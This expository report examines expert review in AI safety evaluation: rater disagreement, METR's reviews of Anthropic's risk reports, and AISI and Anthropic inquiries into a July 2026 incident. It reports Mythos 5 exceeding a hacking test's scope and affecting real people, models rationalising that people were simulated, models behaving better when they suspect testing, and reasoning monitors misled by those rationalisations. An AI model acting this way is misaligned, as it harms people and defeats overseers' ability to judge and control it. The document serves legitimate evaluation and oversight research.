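For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. The first marked 161 as harmful and the second 103. They agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, which implies that the first flagged 68 pairs that the second cleared, while the second flagged only 10 that the first cleared. This imbalance suggests that they used different thresholds for harm rather than making occasional mistakes.

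The AI judge marked 163 pairs as harmful and agreed more closely with the first person than the two people did with each other. Its total is almost exactly right if the first person's labels are treated as correct, but nearly 60% too high if the second person's are. The two people's rates differ by 5.5 percentage points, and labelling more pairs would only measure that difference more precisely.

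Specialists can disagree even more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists independently rated 360 AI responses to invented users with mental health problems, using a shared scoring guide that covered eight qualities. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

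For some qualities, the psychiatrists' average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that they had different priorities. One put safety first, another focused first on keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to the person's culture. The same response could therefore be good by one standard and poor by another. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each view is in the profession, but it does show that shared training and instructions don't guarantee a common standard.

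Jafari and colleagues advise against averaging such ratings into a consensus, because the average may represent a standard that none of the experts holds. An evaluator can instead calculate a separate corrected rate from each expert's labels. This requires every expert to label the same random sample, which costs more than dividing it among them. If the rates are 6%, 9% and 14%, publishing only the average would conceal that the answer depends mainly on what counts as harm.

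Some disagreements have a correct answer, which a third person can find by checking the evidence. For example, one expert may have overlooked a command in a transcript. When the experts have seen the same facts and still disagree, the evaluator has to choose a definition of harm, write it into the scoring guide and have the experts label the sample again. The evaluator should choose the definition before anyone sees which one makes the model look better.

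## Expert review in decisions to release frontier models

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, it has to judge whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Evaluators can correct a count of harmful transcripts by having experts label some of them, but they can't check an estimate of catastrophic risk this way because the catastrophe hasn't happened. Even if it never happens, that wouldn't prove a low estimate right, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't occur. Companies therefore support their risk claims with both automated scores and expert opinion, and outside experts sometimes review the result.

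### When a model passes nearly every test

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises stronger safeguards once a model's abilities reach certain thresholds. One threshold concerns the automation of AI research and development (R&D).

Automated tests can show that a model is below such a threshold only while it still fails some of them. Once it passes nearly all of them, the tests are saturated, and a model slightly above their level gets the same score as one far above it. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated R&D were saturated by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less confidence than before.

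Anthropic could also judge how much AI was speeding up its own work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software. Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Software can count lines of code, but estimating how much AI speeds up research takes judgment, because nobody observed how fast the research would have gone without AI. Suppose coding used to take 40% of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times as fast. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the project needs 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. If AI also makes the rest 1.3 times as fast, the project needs about 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50 of the original time, so research is twice as fast. The estimate therefore depends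 on how much AI helps with tasks such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, which coding tests don't measure.

A company can survey its researchers about this. They know the work better than outsiders do, but they have a conflict of interest, because a high estimate could delay a product they helped build, and they may own company stock. Surveying more of them doesn't remove a bias they share. If their errors have an average correlation of 0.5, 20 researchers are equivalent to only about 1.9 independent judges (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5)), according to the formula that Hossain and colleagues applied to AI graders.

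Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated R&D and for new biological and chemical weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the changed definitions and objects that the company concedes problems without changing its conclusions. A new definition can be better, especially if the old one was vague, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is better or just more convenient for Anthropic, which writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Reporting the verdict under both definitions would help.

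The report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the reasoning, but its approval is poor evidence that Claude models aren't hiding misconduct, because a model that was hiding it would probably approve too.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Misalignment is a tendency to act in ways the developers did not intend. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that severe, general misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment.

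Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Its stronger overall verdict depends on combining the four. If each ground halves the odds of misalignment, four independent grounds reduce the odds to a sixteenth of their original value, but four that would all fail for the same reason reduce them only to half. Models that behave better when they suspect they are being tested could undermine several of these grounds at once, and Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

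In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

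That last doubt is about sensitivity. Suppose a method gives a "low" verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when the risk is high. A "low" verdict then raises the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only about 1.2 (95 ÷ 80).

The reasons behind a verdict matter most when the next model arrives. In the invented example below, a company and a reviewer agree on the current model's risk, but the company bases this judgment on the model's good alignment and the reviewer bases it on the model's weak capabilities.

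| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is seriously misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe | 5% | 0.5% |
| Risk today | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if a more capable model raises the second chance to 10% | 0.2% | 2% |

The sides agree today but differ tenfold about the later model. An evaluator who records only the verdict will miss this disagreement, so each side should also record which facts would change its mind.

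For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

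METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August one. METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but each time it also disputed another point.

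| Review | What METR could use | What METR disputed |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | How sensitive the alignment assessment was |
| May, automated R&D | Additional non-public material | Whether the evidence supported the conclusion |
| October, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Whether the evidence could rule out misalignment |
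| November, automated R&D | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Whether the models were still below the early-warning threshold |

The November dispute has the clearest practical consequence. METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, even though the risk of catastrophe was low. A threshold that triggers precautions is of little use if the company recognises only months later that a model has crossed it.

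In these reviews, METR knew Anthropic's conclusion before giving its own, just as an unblinded second reader of mammograms knows the first reader's conclusion. In March, METR also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review. The arrangement goes back to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), for which METR (2025) also received a draft internal review and interviewed key employees. A reviewer has to read an argument to criticise it, but could first record an estimate based on the evidence alone.

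METR keeps a good record of how its opinions change. For the March and May reviews, METR (2026) published both its original assessment and the one it wrote after Anthropic had revised or promised to revise its report. An appendix lists the differences, so readers can check which criticisms Anthropic's revisions resolved.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses non-public data to give the reviewers' own view of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

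Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could state that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions. The redactions at Anthropic matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might interpret it differently can't see it.

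### Two inquiries into one incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking test at AISI and took actions that affected real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems, and staff then investigated. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October.

In its written reasoning, the model had described the people as simulated, but the transcript alone didn't show whether this belief had caused its conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the case.

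When a long task outgrows a model's memory, the model receives a summary of earlier work. The researchers made new versions of this summary at key moments and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the people were real and outside the test. They then either let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about its situation. Software without internet access simulated the results of every action, so the replays could not affect anyone.

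With about four additions, the model usually answered that continuing would be harmful and against the rules, but its conduct did not change even with all 16. An expert who relied on interviews with the model would therefore have misjudged how it would act.

The size of this discrepancy also depended on the wording of the question. Six of seven models frequently acted against their own answers when the researchers asked about harm to real people, but the researchers found clear evidence of a discrepancy in just three when they asked only whether the person was real.

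Next, the researchers listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid and used software to measure how often each appeared in the models' answers. All the invalid justifications supported the idea that the person was simulated. Random mistakes should support both conclusions, so the team suspected motivated reasoning, in which the desired conclusion shapes how the model reads the evidence. The list depends on expert judgment, so a stronger check would have other experts classify the justifications without knowing which model gave them or what the team suspected.

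To find out whether the incident was isolated, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The share of runs that reached the most serious stage ranged from 0% to 60%. AISI used its own version of Petri with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running the scenarios, so part of its check on Anthropic's models depended on another Anthropic model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the test. One chapter examines the main transcript closely, and another considers the other eight. AISI concentrated on the main transcript and then compared models from different companies.

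Anthropic's earlier assessment of four other incidents shows how replays can correct an expert's reading. In July, the company had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. After replaying the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied only on the models' stated beliefs.

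When Anthropic tested its new automated monitors on the most serious of these incidents, the monitors that read the model's reasoning made the same mistake by accepting the claim that the environment was simulated. Adding such a monitor to the original expert reading would have produced agreement without correcting the error.

Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. Evaluators could similarly ask some human experts to interpret the logs before reading the model's explanation.

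Järviniemi and colleagues say that AISI and Anthropic worked closely together on their analyses of the July incident and discussed their findings, although AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent. A small number of researchers at each organisation could use the unredacted transcripts. Sharing evidence probably improved both analyses, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if neither group had seen the other's findings. AISI is also giving METR access for a third review.

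XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both accounts found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but differ on why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. AISI therefore can't confidently attribute the newer models' lower rates of unsanctioned conduct to better alignment.

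Anthropic has evidence from training that AISI lacks. It reported in its earlier assessment that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This supports the training explanation but doesn't exclude the other, because the same exercises could teach a model to recognise tests. The two organisations could investigate this together by comparing models trained with and without the added exercises, using scenarios that both models rate as equally realistic.

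The incidents also matter for release decisions, because Anthropic had no warning from its audits before release of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, but has since added one.

### A setup error in AISI's hardest hacking test

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability as "High" or, above that, "Critical". A model can reach Critical by finding unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real-world critical systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. No automated test can check all of this, so experts have to decide how far a result on a simulated network carries over to real ones.

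In its December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, AISI found that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models worked unaided, but their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more starting access than AISI intended.

The error could only have made the task easier, so a failure would have been more convincing evidence than a success. The successes show what the models can do from where they actually started, but not whether they could have reached that point themselves.

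AISI still concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models had to do original security research, which the extra access doesn't explain. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If Sol had the same access, its failure is good evidence that the access alone was not enough.

The phrase "every completed run" also leaves out runs that ended early, some of which may have been going badly. Repeating the test with the intended access would settle more than further discussion of the flawed runs. It would be cheap by the standards of expert review, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

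*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, had reached a more limited conclusion. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's network was also hardened, but the two results may not conflict, because the evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

AISI knew OpenAI's rating when it published its conclusion, so its second opinion was not blinded. But the usual conflict of interest was weaker because OpenAI had given its own models the more alarming rating.

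### Binding thresholds or expert discretion

A binding threshold fixes the consequence before anyone sees the result. For example, a company could promise not to release a model that solves a certain test network until specific safeguards are in place. Outsiders can then check whether it kept its promise. The company also can't decide after an expensive training run that the test was less important than it had thought.

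Experts who overrule formulas have a poor record, which is a reason to make thresholds binding. Another is commercial pressure, which affects a company's staff most when a model is almost ready for release. Dissenters inside the company can also cite a fixed rule, whereas if the decision is fully discretionary they have to persuade the people who want to proceed.

One argument for discretion is that tests can be saturated or give wrong scores, as the physics tests with faulty answer keys did. A company that followed such scores mechanically might delay a safe model or release a dangerous one. Thresholds also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, such as the mixed signals missing from Anthropic's audits.

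A further difficulty is that some models recognise tests. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include a "blocking" alignment evaluation that it runs before using a model internally. In 89% of runs of AISI's simulated scenarios, Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. AISI's tests were separate from OpenAI's evaluation, but passing any alignment test is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, so someone has to check for this before applying the rule.

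A release policy can give experts discretion over whether a score is valid but not over what follows from it. Under such a policy, a score above the threshold would trigger safeguards automatically. Experts who believed the test was faulty could fix it and run it again, but the safeguards would stay in place until the new result was in. Experts could also demand safeguards when the score was below the threshold if they found something the test didn't measure.

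Letting any one expert demand safeguards makes false alarms more likely. Suppose five experts review a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly demanding safeguards. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Requiring two experts to agree lowers this to about 2%, but a danger that only one expert notices would then go unaddressed. A company could let one expert delay a release for a few days while others examine the evidence behind the concern, and require a second expert's agreement to extend the delay.
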